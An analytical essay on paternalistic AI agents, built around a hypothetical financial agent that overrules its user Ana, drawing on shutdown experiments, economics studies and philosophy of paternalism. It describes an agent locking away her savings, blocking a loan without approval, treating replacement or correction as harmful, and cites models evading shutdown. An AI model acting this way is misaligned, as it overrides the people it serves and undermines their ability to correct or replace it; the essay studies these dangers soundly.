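An agent could bypass Ana in all of these ways without gaining lasting power. The off-switch game ends after one decision, and the assistant that runs legacy code gains no lasting power over the user's computer. But Ana's agent makes decisions about her money for years. If it is willing to overrule her, that gives it at least three reasons to secure a lasting ability to do so.

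The agent may take control to prevent mistakes the user has not yet made. In the earlier example, where Ana errs 30 percent of the time, the agent expected to gain 1.3 for her by acting alone (7 − 5.7). If it expects 50 such decisions a year, the expected gain is 65. Overruling her each time would give her 50 chances to notice and object, but moving her savings into accounts with long notice periods could settle many of the decisions in advance. The agent would accept up to 65 a year in lost interest or inconvenience to her to do this. If the true chance of harm is 40 percent, though, she would lose 3.8 per decision compared with being asked, or 190 a year.

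The agent may also want to prevent Ana from replacing it. If its successor would always ask her, the agent expects her to get 5.7 per decision instead of 7. It can therefore see being replaced as a harm to her, even if it doesn't value its own survival. An update that made it more deferential would look just as harmful. Tarsney illustrates the general reason with an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. Changing it to want fewer would probably lead to fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to protect its current goal.

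The more confident an agent is that its plans won't harm Ana, the stronger its reason to resist correction, even if its confidence is misplaced. An agent that sees no chance of harm expects her to lose 3 per decision if she switches to a successor that always asks, compared with 1.3 for an agent that sees a 10 percent chance.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a related theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Under six assumptions, the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when it keeps running. Most of the assumptions are standard conditions on rational choice, but one is that the agent cares only about the results and not about whether it tampered with the button. An agent that objected to tampering in itself could prefer to keep running and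 still leave the button alone. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up, but drops it when asked.

Shutdown experiments provide some evidence about existing models. Thorstad describes a 2026 study by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models released in 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) found ways to continue in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them exactly how to let the shutdown happen. Explaining that a more capable system would replace them also eliminated it.

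The experiments suggest that some models will avoid shutdown to finish a task, at least when their instructions are unclear. They didn't test whether a model would resist a replacement it expected to be worse for its user. A caring agent shouldn't object to a more capable successor, but it might object to one that would let Ana lend the 40,000.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

An agent may also hold money back to influence how Ana behaves. In 1975, the economist James Buchanan described a version of this problem as the *Samaritan's dilemma*. Someone who reliably helps people in need gives them less reason to avoid needing help. The Samaritan could threaten to refuse, but once the person is in trouble, refusing would hurt someone the Samaritan cares about. A person who understands this will not believe the threat.

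Ana and her agent could be in the same position with the reserve. Suppose if she overspends this month, the agent can either cover her bills from the reserve or leave them unpaid. The first number in each cell of the table is Ana's long-term welfare as the agent judges it, and the second is how satisfied she is with the month.

| | Agent covers any shortfall | Agent leaves bills unpaid |
|---|---|---|
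| Ana keeps to her budget | 10, 5 | 10, 5 |
| Ana overspends | 6, 8 | 2, 1 |

Once Ana has overspent, the agent prefers to cover her bills, because it gets 6 if it covers them and 2 if it doesn't. Ana can predict this, so she overspends and gets 8 instead of the 5 she would get by keeping to her budget. The agent ends up with 6 instead of 10. If Ana believed the agent would leave the bills unpaid, she would keep to her budget, because overspending would then get her only 1. But the agent cares too much about her to carry out a threat to leave them unpaid.

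The agent could avoid the problem by acting before Ana does. If it locked away all the money beyond her budget, she couldn't overspend, and it would get the 10 without threatening her. An agent that cared less about her unpaid bills could make the threat believable without locking anything away, so in this case the agent restricts Ana partly because it cares about her.

The comparison with Buchanan's Samaritan has limits. The Samaritan decides whether to give away his own money, while the agent would be withholding Ana's. The argument also assumes that she overspends because she expects a rescue. If she would have spent the money anyway, on a wedding for example, locking it away would stop her from doing something she wanted to do without correcting any incentive the agent had created.

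The agent and Ana also no longer share a payoff, whereas they do in the off-switch game and in Garber and colleagues' model. In those models, Ana's own preferences determine what is good for her, and her choices are evidence of it. Here the agent has its own standard for what is good for her and treats her satisfaction with overspending as a temptation to manage, so it could restrict her even if it were certain what she wants.

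### Does caring about someone make power useful?

These arguments suggest that an agent that cares about Ana's welfare would find control useful. One objection is that such an agent may have no clearly "more powerful" option to choose. Tarsney proved that positions can't always be ranked by power when an agent's goals are unknown.

The objection is weaker here because the agent's goal is roughly known. Someone who also knew the agent's estimates could rank its options by how much it expects each to improve Ana's welfare, without a general measure of power. The comparison between 7 for acting alone and 5.7 for asking is one such ranking.

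A paternalistic agent can also take control by making assets unavailable to everyone, including itself, so an inspector who looks only for an agent that hoards resources could miss it. When the agent moves Ana's savings into an account with 90 days' notice, neither of them can spend the money during that time. On a measure that counts the agent's options, this is a loss of power, but the agent may have gained by its own standard, because the loan to her brother can no longer go ahead in time.

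Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence predicts an agent's behaviour better when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent could gain similar power on a small scale, such as complete control over Ana's accounts. It could then do everything it could do with partial control, including anything she might ask for. If it could get complete control without risk or any other downside, it would have no reason to settle for less, unless it objected to taking control from her.

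Whether an agent has such objections depends on what else it values. Thorstad discusses whether advanced AI systems would resist shutdown when their actions threatened an existential catastrophe. He points out that an agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences and well-being, and that these could conflict with self-preservation, so showing that staying in operation would help with one goal isn't enough to show that the agent would resist. The point also applies to household finances, but in Ana's case, respect for preferences and concern for well-being can conflict with each other. Respect for her preferences gives the agent a reason to release her savings, while concern for her well-being, as the agent judges it, gives it a reason to keep them locked away. Thorstad's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that every caring agent would take control, but not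 to doubt that a paternalistic one would.

In a later essay on power-seeking, Carlsmith agrees that having some incentive to seek power isn't enough to make an agent seek it, and says his earlier work was too vague about this. The agent must care about outcomes far enough ahead to make use of the power, which is more likely in a long-running job like Ana's than in a quick errand. It must also prefer seeking power to its best cooperative alternative, after allowing for the chance of failure and any dislike of what it would have to do to get it.

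Ana's agent could cooperate by warning her about the loan and then sending the money. Suppose it thinks that blocking the loan instead would be worth 20,000 more to her. If she discovers the attempt in time, she will make the loan anyway and dismiss the agent, which it counts as a loss to her of 10,000. If the agent cares only about these results, it will try to block the loan when it thinks the chance of success is above one in three. If it is also averse to defying her, and gives that aversion the same weight as a loss of 15,000, it will try only when it thinks the chance is above five in six.

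Such an aversion is part of *corrigibility*, an agent's disposition to let its principal correct, redirect, replace or shut it down. The aversion can't have this effect if it is only a belief that defying Ana tends to turn out badly for her. The agent would already have counted those bad results when it estimated the value of blocking the loan, and it would set the belief aside whenever it was confident that a case was an exception.

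## What do people and AI systems do when they decide for someone else's good?

Economists have run experiments in which people can restrict a stranger's choices without gaining anything. The results are relevant to Ana's agent because a language model learns from human writing and from human ratings of its answers, so it may pick up human habits of helping. Related experiments measure how reluctant people are to give up a decision, even when giving it up would earn them more.

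### Restricting a stranger's options

In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) asked 303 people in Cologne, called Choice Architects, to decide which payment options a later participant, called a Chooser, could have. Each menu had three options, and taking more money on the day meant getting less overall. The last column gives the share of Choice Architects who withheld each option on one of these menus.

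| Option | Today | In six months | Total | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | €15 | 5.3% |
| Middle | €2 | €9 | €11 | 14.5% |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 | €6 | 31.4% |

The architects' pay did not depend on what they withheld. They could express an opinion without removing an option, by sending the Chooser a message or putting a red asterisk beside an option to advise against it. Removing an option also could not spare the Chooser a struggle with temptation, because he ranked all three options without knowing which were available and then received the available option he had ranked highest.

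Even so, 62 percent of the architects withheld at least one option in the main part of the experiment. Most of them consistently removed the less patient options and left the more patient ones. Each extra euro that a Chooser would lose by taking an option also raised its removal rate by 2.9 percentage points.

Most architects thought they were helping. When they withheld something, they said the smaller set was better for the Chooser 65 percent of the time and worse 26 percent of the time. Some of the "worse" answers may reflect confusion, since it is odd to impose a restriction and then call it harmful. A second measure gave architects a reason to answer truthfully, because their answers could change the Chooser's pay. It also suggested that architects thought they were helping, but for restrictions they had chosen themselves, the result was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

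Architects might also restrict people because they enjoy interfering or find it less boring than doing nothing. To test this, Ambuehl and colleagues replaced the delayed payment with an experimental currency. Each Chooser had a private exchange rate, so architects could interfere as easily as before but had no grounds for thinking that a Chooser wanted the wrong thing. The share of rounds in which architects restricted the Chooser and called it helpful fell from 26.0 to 11.7 percent. More than half of these restrictions therefore seem to have depended on disapproval of impatience. The rest could come from a taste for control or a wish to prevent careless mistakes.

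In another test, the experimenters removed the least patient option themselves. If architects enjoyed control and only needed an excuse for it, they should then have removed the middle option more often. Ambuehl and colleagues found no evidence that enjoying control was the main motive.

### Whose idea of a good choice?

Economists often justify paternalism by pointing to *present bias*, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. Someone who wanted to protect Choosers from this bias should restrict them less when no reward is immediate. To test this, Ambuehl and colleagues postponed every payment on some menus by a week. The architects expected the delay to make Choosers more patient, but restricted them at least as much as without it. They seem to have disapproved of impatience in general.

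The architects' own preferences influenced how strictly they restricted others. Several days before the laboratory session, they had made similar choices for themselves online. Those who were more patient with their own money imposed more patience on others, and believed more strongly that restrictions helped. If the architects had been trying to protect others from weaknesses they saw in themselves, those who regretted their own impatience should have imposed the strictest limits. Ambuehl and colleagues call this pattern *ideals-projective paternalism*, meaning that people restrict others as if their own ideals were right for everyone.

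The architects also overestimated how far others shared their preferences. Patient architects set stricter limits than impatient ones, but both groups expected their limits to affect Choosers about equally often. The architects therefore tended to underestimate how many people they were overruling. Ana's agent could make the same mistake if it locked up her savings because it assumed she would hardly ever want a large sum at short notice.

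The architects paid some attention to what Choosers said about themselves. In some rounds they knew whether the Chooser was patient or impatient, and whether he was happy about it. On average, they let impatient people who regretted their decisions take €0.31 less on the day than impatient people who were content, a small difference on a menu where the largest early payment was €5. Many architects still withheld the least patient option from people who said they were happy to be impatient.

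### Correcting a mistake and taking away a choice

Ana's agent could warn her that new restaurants often fail, or it could stop her from making the loan. *Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) studied how willing Americans are to do each. Its two experiments had 8,004 and 6,033 participants, recruited to resemble the general population. Each participant made one decision about a stranger's bonus, and the researchers carried out one in five decisions.

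The stranger could have a safe $4 or a gamble with an even chance of $10 or nothing. The participant knew that the stranger was wrong about the odds and was about to take the gamble, but would have preferred the $4 with the right information. Some participants could correct the stranger's information and leave the choice open. Others could only take the choice away and assign the $4. Either intervention would give the stranger $4, so a participant who cared only about the result should have been equally willing to make either.

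In the first experiment, more than 85 percent of participants corrected the stranger's information when they could, but only about a third took the choice away when that was the only way to help. That share was similar whether the stranger had miscalculated the odds (33.5 percent) or had received false information from someone else (30.0 percent).

The second experiment added a group who had to assign one of the two bonuses and could not leave the decision to the stranger.

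| What the participant could do | Share who did it |
|---|---|
| Correct the information | 82.5% |
| Assign the $4, when they had to assign something | 69.8% |
| Take the choice away and assign the $4 | 35.4% |

From these shares, Bartling and colleagues estimate how common different attitudes are. They treat the 35.4 percent who took the choice away as people who put the stranger's welfare first and judge it by the stranger's preferences. The gap between 69.8 and 35.4 percent suggests that another 34.4 percent agreed that the $4 was better for the stranger but wouldn't take the choice away. The 17.5 percent who didn't even correct the information appear to have thought the gamble was better for the stranger. The remaining 12.7 percent apparently favoured the gamble too but valued an informed choice more. These attitudes are inferred by comparing different groups of people, since nobody faced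 all three decisions, and careless answers could also have shifted the shares.

In the group that had to assign a bonus, three in ten participants gave the stranger the gamble, although they had been told that an informed stranger would prefer the $4. Participants more willing to take risks themselves were less likely to assign the safe payment, which is consistent with the projection that Ambuehl and colleagues found. The gamble also pays more on average, $5 instead of $4. An AI agent that tried to maximize Ana's average payoff would therefore choose the gamble too, and all the money would still go to her.

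The two studies don't necessarily disagree about how paternalistic people are, because they involve different problems. In *Free to Fail?*, a stranger gets the odds wrong, and correcting the mistake is enough to change the choice. In the study by Ambuehl and colleagues, where many architects removed options even though they could give advice, an impatient Chooser may understand the options perfectly and still want €4 today. Ana's loan is more like the second case. If she has seen the failure rates and still wants to lend the money, more information may not change her mind, and the wide support for informing people in *Free to Fail?* is little evidence of what they would do then.

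### Keeping a decision at a cost

The architects decided for other people. Some experiments instead test whether people will hand over a decision that affects their own income. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned Aghion and Tirole's model of authority into a card game and ran it with 504 participants in Zurich, including those in control treatments.

In each round, a principal and an agent saw 36 cards. One was face up and worth 10 points to each of them. The principal's favourite, worth 40 points to the principal, and the agent's favourite, worth 40 to the agent, were hidden among the others. The rest were worth nothing. Each player could pay for a better chance of learning where the favourites were. Before they searched, the principal chose whether to keep the right to pick the card or give that right to the agent.

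In two versions of the game, the agent's favourite option also paid the principal 35 points. Handing over the decision was the better choice in these versions, because an agent with authority had more reason to search and the principal lost little if the agent picked that option. The model predicted that handing over would raise the principal's expected earnings from 23.3 points to 24.0 in one version and 25.6 in the other. But principals handed over the decision in only about 40 percent of these cases. Pessimism about the agents doesn't explain their reluctance, because they had reasonable expectations of how hard the agents would search.

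A dislike of being overruled seems to explain part of people's reluctance to delegate. A principal who has given up authority may learn where her favourite card is and then watch the agent pick a different one. She earns the same from the agent's card whether or not she knew where her favourite was. Yet principals who had been overruled were significantly less likely to delegate in the next round than those who had stayed uninformed. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people anticipate regret, because an informed principal can see what she would have earned by keeping control.

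Keeping control in this game was not a way for the principal to help the agent. In some versions, the principal's reluctance to give up control also lowered the agent's earnings.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured this reluctance. A principal and an agent could each run a project, and more effort made success more likely. The principal stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent to hand over the project. At that level, keeping the decision and handing it over should have been equally attractive to her, after allowing for her attitude to risk and her concern for the agent's earnings.

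Keeping the decision and handing it over each amounted to a gamble with known odds and payoffs. Later, the experimenters showed the principal both gambles among others, without mentioning the earlier game, and asked what guaranteed payment she would accept in place of each. If she had placed no value on making the decision herself, she would have given the same answer for both. On average, principals valued the gamble they got by handing over the decision 16.7 percent more than the one they got by keeping it, which means they had been turning down better gambles to stay in charge.

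The main sessions had 104 participants, mostly students, and the result held across ten versions of the game. Principals gave up more when the stakes were higher. They also gave up more when their interests were more closely aligned with the agent's, so they were probably not just protecting themselves against an agent who wanted something else. Ana might therefore mind losing a decision even to an agent that would have made the same choice.

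The off-switch models include no value for deciding for oneself. In the earlier example, the agent would ask Ana only if she erred less than about 18 percent of the time. If she puts the same 16.7 percent premium on choices about her savings, adding it to the value of asking would raise that limit to about 27 percent. The premium comes from small gambles in a laboratory, so it is a poor guide to the right figure for a family loan, but an agent that leaves it out will ask too rarely.

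### Which findings could carry over to an AI agent?

Projection could carry over to AI agents most easily. Training can give a language model a standard for what a sensible person would do, even though the model doesn't need €4 today and has no savings. Much written financial advice recommends saving and warns against lending to relatives. If an agent knows little about Ana, it may rely on that advice, much as the architects relied on their own patience.

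The effect could be more uniform with AI agents than it is among people. A Chooser in Cologne might have had a strict architect or one of the 38 percent who never withheld anything. Users of the same AI agent would all face the same standard, and those with unusual plans would be overruled repeatedly. An agent that has read years of Ana's messages should need to guess less than an architect who knew nothing about the Chooser, but that helps only if the agent uses the messages to learn what she wants, not just to predict when she will depart from the standard.

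It is less clear whether a liking for control would carry over to AI agents. Fehr and colleagues' explanation depends on regret, and their experiment gives no reason to attribute regret to a program. But training could produce similar behaviour without any feeling. Suppose an agent earns a high score in training for each task it completes, and a user's veto leaves the task incomplete. Training would then strengthen whatever makes vetoes less likely, including not asking the user. An observer who saw the agent's reluctance to give up decisions might wrongly conclude that it enjoys making them.

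AI models might also pick up people's preference for informing over restricting, since they learn from answers that people rate. A rater who would correct someone's mistake about the odds and leave the choice to them would presumably prefer an assistant that did the same. But about a third of the participants in *Free to Fail?* accepted the restriction, and raters who share that view might reward an assistant for restricting choices.

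Most models in Liu's negotiation benchmark exceeded their authority more often than they accepted bad terms. One would expect this pattern from paternalistic agents, but it is weak evidence of paternalism because a model that loses track of its instructions would also produce it. The benchmark records whether a model asked, but doesn't record its reasons for not asking.

The design that Ambuehl and colleagues used could help separate these explanations. A language model could take the architect's place, with the same menus and the same ability to advise. If it withheld options from a user it had already advised, forgetting to ask would not explain the result. Researchers could then tell the model that the user is impatient and content, and see whether it relaxes the limit. The version with private exchange rates would show whether it also restricts people when it has no reason to disapprove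 of what they want. Asking the model for its reasons would tell researchers less, since a model can produce a plausible explanation that had no influence on its choice.

### Control taken and control handed over

An agent can end up making a decision because it bypassed the user or because the user no longer wanted to be asked. Liu's models accepted deals without the required approval, while users of Anthropic's programming agent turned off its requests for permission.

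Ana's agent took control when it moved her savings without asking. If she had told it to stop bothering her about electricity tariffs, she would have handed over that decision, but not the decision about the loan to her brother. An agent that treats every permission as a general one might act as if she had handed over both.

In experiments on decision rights in Zurich, people gave up income to keep control, which makes it look surprising that users of AI agents often seem to give so much of it away. Part of the explanation may be that a person can feel overruled only if she had a view of her own. Fehr and colleagues ran a version of their game in which the principal always stayed uninformed after delegating the decision, so the agent could never overrule her. Principals delegated significantly more often in this version than in one where delegating was more profitable but the agent could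 overrule them. Ana has no opinion about most insurance policies, so when her agent picks one, she doesn't feel a loss of control or the reluctance to delegate that might have protected her.

Handing over a decision also changes how people behave afterwards. Between 30 and 50 percent of the players without authority made no effort to find out what the cards were worth, although a small effort would nearly always have been worth its low cost. In Aghion and Tirole's model, such players search less but do not stop. A user who hands over her finances might stop looking at them altogether, even if the agent never discourages her.

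In the card game, the principal got the decision back at the start of every round, so someone who disliked being overruled could keep it next time. But Ana may not feel overruled until her agent refuses to send the 40,000, and by then she can't easily take the decision back.

These experiments also involved strangers and lasted a few hours at most, and the AI tests described earlier were short too. None of them can show how the balance of control between user and agent shifts over a year of paying bills. To measure this, a study could follow people whose agents have standing access to their accounts, and record who started each change in permissions, how often the agent acted without asking, and how often users tried to take a decision back. It would also have to include some requests the agent considers unwise.

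## Is the control wrong if the user ends up better off?

Suppose Ana's brother borrows the money from a bank instead, and his restaurant closes within a year. Ana is better off because her agent refused to send the 40,000 she would have lost, but she no longer decides what happens to her savings. Philosophers disagree about whether she has a complaint and what it would be.

### What counts as paternalism

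Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for a paternalistic act in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. The act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it happens without their consent, and the person doing it acts only because they believe it will be good for the other person. The agent's refusal meets all three conditions, and so does moving Ana's savings into the account with 90 days' notice. She didn't object at the time, but she can't have consented to something she didn't know about.

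Dworkin finds the interference condition the hardest to pin down. In one of his examples, a father doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend in the first child's interests. This doesn't seem to interfere with the first child's liberty, because the child had no claim to the inheritance. That reasoning doesn't apply to Ana, who already owned her savings.

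The philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted *soft* paternalism and rejected *hard* paternalism. In John Stuart Mill's example of a damaged bridge, a soft paternalist would stop someone from crossing only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he does, while a hard paternalist might still stop him. As Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg thought that a choice deserves protection if it is voluntary enough, and that it must be more voluntary when the possible harm is large or irreversible.

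Losing 40,000 would be serious, so a soft paternalist could accept a delay of a day or two while the agent shows Ana how often restaurants fail and checks that nobody is pressuring her. If she still wanted to lend the money, the agent would have to send it. If the agent waited out the notice period and then found another excuse, that would be hard paternalism. Feinberg was writing about criminal law, and Arneson is unsure how far he meant to restrict private individuals, but Feinberg's reasons seem to apply to them too.

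Ana wants a comfortable retirement, which the loan endangers, but she also wants to help her brother. By blocking the loan, the agent decides which of these ends matters more, though it might say that it is only correcting her choice of means. Dworkin calls correcting a person's choice of means *weak* paternalism and overriding their ends *strong* paternalism.

### Does Ana know her own good best?

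In his earlier article *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill's objection to paternalism. One is the utilitarian argument that people usually know their own good best, so interference tends to leave them worse off. Dworkin points out that this can establish only a presumption against interfering, because a tendency allows for exceptions.

An agent that has read thousands of restaurant accounts is a plausible exception. It was right about the restaurant, and Ana was wrong if she expected the business to succeed. But the agent may still have been wrong about what the loan was worth to her. She may have thought that giving her brother his one chance was worth the likely loss of the money, and the restaurant's closure doesn't refute that.

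The presumption also holds if the agent can't tell its good interventions from its bad ones. Suppose it overrules Ana 100 times, always with confidence. She gains 1,000 each of the 80 times it is right, and loses 5,000 each of the 20 times it is wrong because she misses something she can't get back. She ends up 20,000 worse off. With these stakes, the agent would have to be right more than five times in six to help her overall.

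Pope lists the developmental value of choice as a separate argument against paternalism. People learn to judge by making decisions, so an agent that spares Ana a mistake may also leave her less able to judge the next proposal. But this argument is also about results, and an agent could include that effect in its calculations.

All of these points are good reasons for Ana not to let a present-day agent overrule her, but they weaken as agents improve. None would still apply to an agent that understood her well and was nearly always right.

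### Does choosing have value whatever the outcome?

The other argument Dworkin finds in Mill applies even when people choose badly. Mill wrote that a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if it is not the best in itself. Followers of Immanuel Kant similarly argue that denying a competent adult the right to decide, however mistaken she may be, treats her as a means to her own good. On this view, Ana's complaint is as strong after the restaurant closes as before.

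In the Zurich experiments, people gave up income to keep a decision, which is evidence that they like to be in charge. An agent could measure that preference and compensate them for overriding it. But the Kantian objection would apply even if Ana didn't mind losing the decision.

Feinberg compared a person's authority over her own life to a nation's sovereignty over its territory. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) emphasises that he considered this sovereignty all or nothing. On his view, interfering with a competent person's voluntary choice is illegitimate even when a little coercion would prevent a large harm.

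Arneson doubts that sovereignty supports the case against paternalism as much as it appears to. If sovereignty includes a right against interference for one's own good, appealing to it restates the conclusion instead of supporting it. Someone who thinks Ana is simply lucky to have such an agent is unlikely to change their mind when told that she is sovereign over her savings.

### The kindly master

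For the political philosopher Philip Pettit, the wrong lies in Ana's dependence on the agent, which began before it refused her anything. In an interview with Persuasion, he recalls that the Romans explained freedom with the image of a slave whose master is kind and gentle. The slave may do much as he likes, but only because the master is willing to let him.

Pettit calls this dependence *domination*. One party dominates another in a choice if it has the power to interfere at will, whether or not it ever does. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it or misrepresenting it. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) gives the example of a row of open doors with a doorkeeper who can shut any of them. Someone who walks through the door she wants still depends on the doorkeeper's permission.

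In the months when Ana and her agent agreed about everything, the agent blocked none of her choices. But if it could already have blocked a large withdrawal without her being able to stop it, then on Pettit's account she was unfree, although nobody had noticed. Pettit (2026) says explicitly in *Domination and Subordination* that a person can be dominated without being aware of it. A prisoner doesn't become free by learning to like prison, and Ana likewise could not free herself by ceasing to want the loan.

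A capable assistant need not be a master, because a hindrance that remains subject to a person's own will does not reduce her freedom in Pettit's sense. As long as Ana could dismiss the agent in a minute and lose nothing, it could refuse her only if she let it. Similarly, Bales (2024) argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that if basketball players consent to a coach deciding how the team trains and who plays where, the coach has power over them without disempowering them.

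Pettit doesn't demand complete protection from interference either. He thinks people need enough security in their basic liberties, which include managing their own affairs, to look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. An agent that could delay Ana's grocery order by an hour would not threaten that security. But if it could withhold her savings, she would have reason to word her requests in ways it was likely to approve.

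It is less clear that software can dominate anyone, since Pettit writes about people and organisations with wills of their own. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, objects instead to *subordination*, which means ranking below another person in a hierarchy. As Pettit describes this view, both parties must be natural persons and the weaker one must notice the other's greater power. Ana's dependence on a program would then not count as subordination, and neither would the months in which she noticed nothing. But even if software has no will of its own, its provider does. A provider that can update the agent to treat Ana differently has the doorkeeper's power over her, even if it never uses that power.

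### The case for overruling her

Some philosophers defend coercion for a person's own good, including Sarah Conly in her book *Against Autonomy* (2012). Arneson starts from the idea that rights protect interests, and that an action can violate a right while barely affecting the interest behind it. A seat belt law and a theocracy that dictates how to live both interfere with people for their own good, but the seat belt law hardly reduces their control over their lives. Arneson thinks it would be fanatical to refuse, on principle, a slight interference that would prevent an enormous loss.

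Arneson also argues that Feinberg puts too much weight on whether a choice is voluntary. Someone can make a long series of informed, voluntary choices that all end in disaster, while someone else does well on impulse. In one of his examples, a law requires hikers to wear bright clothing in the hunting season. Arneson supposes that the hikers all know the danger, that insurance covers the costs to others and that the hunters would feel no guilt about an accident. He still finds the law sensible, purely because it protects the hikers.

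His other argument is about fairness. People who choose well gain little from paternalism, while people who choose badly, who tend to be worse off already, could gain a lot. A rule against all paternalism therefore favours those who need help least. This is a serious point about AI agents, because a user who repeatedly falls into expensive debt might benefit far more than a careful saver from an agent that sometimes refused her requests.

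These arguments could justify blocking one ruinous decision, but they are a weaker defence of Ana's agent, which gained control over nearly all her savings with no limit on which decisions it could block. Arneson himself says that a life spent "being ordered about by others" is not a good one. He also warns that officials may administer paternalistic laws badly or corruptly, and an agent that enforces its own unpublished rules is harder to check than a legislature.

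The loan also involves more than Ana's own good. According to Arneson, a paternalist overrides both a person's view of her own good and her decision about how far to pursue it over other goals. Ana might agree with the agent that the loan is bad for her and still want to make it for her brother's sake. Evidence that she would end up poorer could not then show that she had made a mistake.

### Incapacity and advance requests

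Even Feinberg's objection to hard paternalism applies only to competent adults. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023), which models how AI systems can help or wrong people, discusses the *substituted judgment* standard for people who can't decide for themselves. A proxy following this standard tries to make the choice the person would have made, given her own goals and values. If Ana developed dementia, an agent following it might still send money to her brother, because she had always put family first.

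Proxies often find it hard to know what someone would have wanted. An agent with years of Ana's messages might do better, but it should not decide whether she has lost capacity, because it could then treat every request it disagreed with as a symptom. In guardianship cases, a court makes that decision.

People can also ask in advance to be restrained. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens safely, and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Such a request is called a *Ulysses contract*. London and Heidari give the example of software that uses simple maths problems to detect when someone is drunk and then stops them from sending messages. They consider such restrictions acceptable because the person asks for them, anticipates a specific behaviour, and limits their duration and scope.

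A request like this could make the agent's refusal legitimate. Suppose that last year, after two bad loans to her brother, Ana had told the agent to refuse a third for six months after she asked for it. The agent would then be holding her to her own decision. If she had only asked it to hold transfers above 5,000 for three days, in case a scammer was pressuring her, it would have to release the 40,000 on the fourth day. Neither request would authorise it to lock up everything she has.

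The case is harder when Ana calmly changes her mind. Feinberg's view allows a past voluntary choice to bind a person now, whereas agency law lets principals revoke an agent's authority even if they promised not to. Mill opposed letting people contract into slavery because it would destroy the freedom that the right to make contracts is meant to protect. His objection would also apply to a request that the agent manage Ana's money for life with no way out, but not to a six-month delay, because she gets the decision back.

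### Thanks given afterwards

After the restaurant closes, Ana might thank the agent for stopping her. Arneson argues that later approval doesn't make an interference any less paternalistic. Young people may choose to smoke knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. If their choice is voluntary, a ban overrides their wishes even if they will regret smoking when they are 60.

Later approval could still be *evidence* that the interference served the person's own aims. London and Heidari adapt an example in which two friends are talking on a subway platform. One, absorbed in the conversation, boards a downtown train although he wants to go uptown, and the other drags him off. The passenger is upset until he learns which train it was. His approval is good evidence because he already wanted to go uptown before his friend intervened and can check the facts for himself.

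Ana's thanks would be weaker evidence, because the agent chooses much of what she sees. Suppose users thank their agents after 90 percent of good interventions. If users can find out independently what happened, they thank their agents after only 30 percent of bad ones, so thanks triple the odds that the intervention was good. If the agent selects the news they see and explains why it acted, they might thank it after 80 percent of bad interventions, and thanks would raise the odds by only an eighth.

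An agent can also shape its user's preferences and beliefs, which Bales notes is one way to exercise power over people. After a year of monthly reports in which the agent praises her growing balance and never mentions her brother, Ana may sincerely care more about the balance. She would then be judging the refusal by a standard that the agent helped create.

Often nobody can check what would have happened without the agent's interference, either. Ana's brother found another lender, which is the only reason she learned that the restaurant failed. If he had given up, nobody would have tested the agent's prediction, and she could have spent years feeling grateful for a rescue she never needed. Her opinion before the agent acted, based on information from other people, would be better evidence of what she wanted.

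### A system that serves its own idea of her interests

London and Heidari set four conditions for overriding a competent adult's choice:

- The person intervening knows what the other would choose if well informed, given her own values.
- She is unaware of some fact that would change her choice.
- There is no way to tell her in time.
- The burden on her doesn't outweigh the risk of letting her go ahead.

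If any condition fails, the paternalism is unjustified. The agent might misjudge Ana's values, and she has seen the failure rates. It also talks to her every day, so it could have told her anything it knew. AI assistants would typically fail on this last point, because they can usually reach their users in seconds. But an agent that held a suspicious payment for an hour while Ana was on a flight could meet all four conditions.

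In their main example of unjustified paternalism, someone worried about an older relative installs a system that reports on her movements. If she values privacy more than safety, the system serves that person's idea of her interests instead of her own. It may still make her safer and work exactly as its designers intended. The same could be true of an agent that protects Ana's savings.

Their formal model helps explain why a gain in wealth might not settle whether the control is wrong. It gives a way of living a separate score for each of a person's goals and doesn't add the scores together. Suppose Ana has two goals, financial security and supporting her brother, each scored out of 10.

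| Option | Security | Supporting her brother |
|---|---|---|
| Make the loan | 4 | 9 |
| Keep the money | 8 | 5 |
| Keep the money, with excellent investments | 10 | 5 |

Making the loan and keeping the money are each better on one goal, so under the model the choice between them is Ana's. London and Heidari hold that a morally permissible interaction must leave her, for every such option, something at least as good on *every* goal. Blocking the loan leaves her nothing that scores 9 on supporting her brother, and excellent investments that raise her security to 10 can't make up for that. The agent could meet London and Heidari's condition by finding her a way to help her brother just as much at less risk, such as arranging a cheap bank loan for him.

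The model has weaknesses that a paternalistic agent could exploit. It counts only a person's considered values, so the agent could dismiss the loan as a passing impulse. It also treats those values as fixed, so it doesn't cover an agent that gradually changes them. London and Heidari say they don't intend the model for automated use, and they expect a person who intervenes to often be wrong about what the other person values.

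### Would a truly caring agent refrain?

A defender of caring agents could reply that Ana's agent misunderstood welfare. If being in charge of her life is part of what is good for her, the agent made her worse off by taking over, in a way her bank balance doesn't show. An agent that truly cared about her would understand this and leave her in charge.

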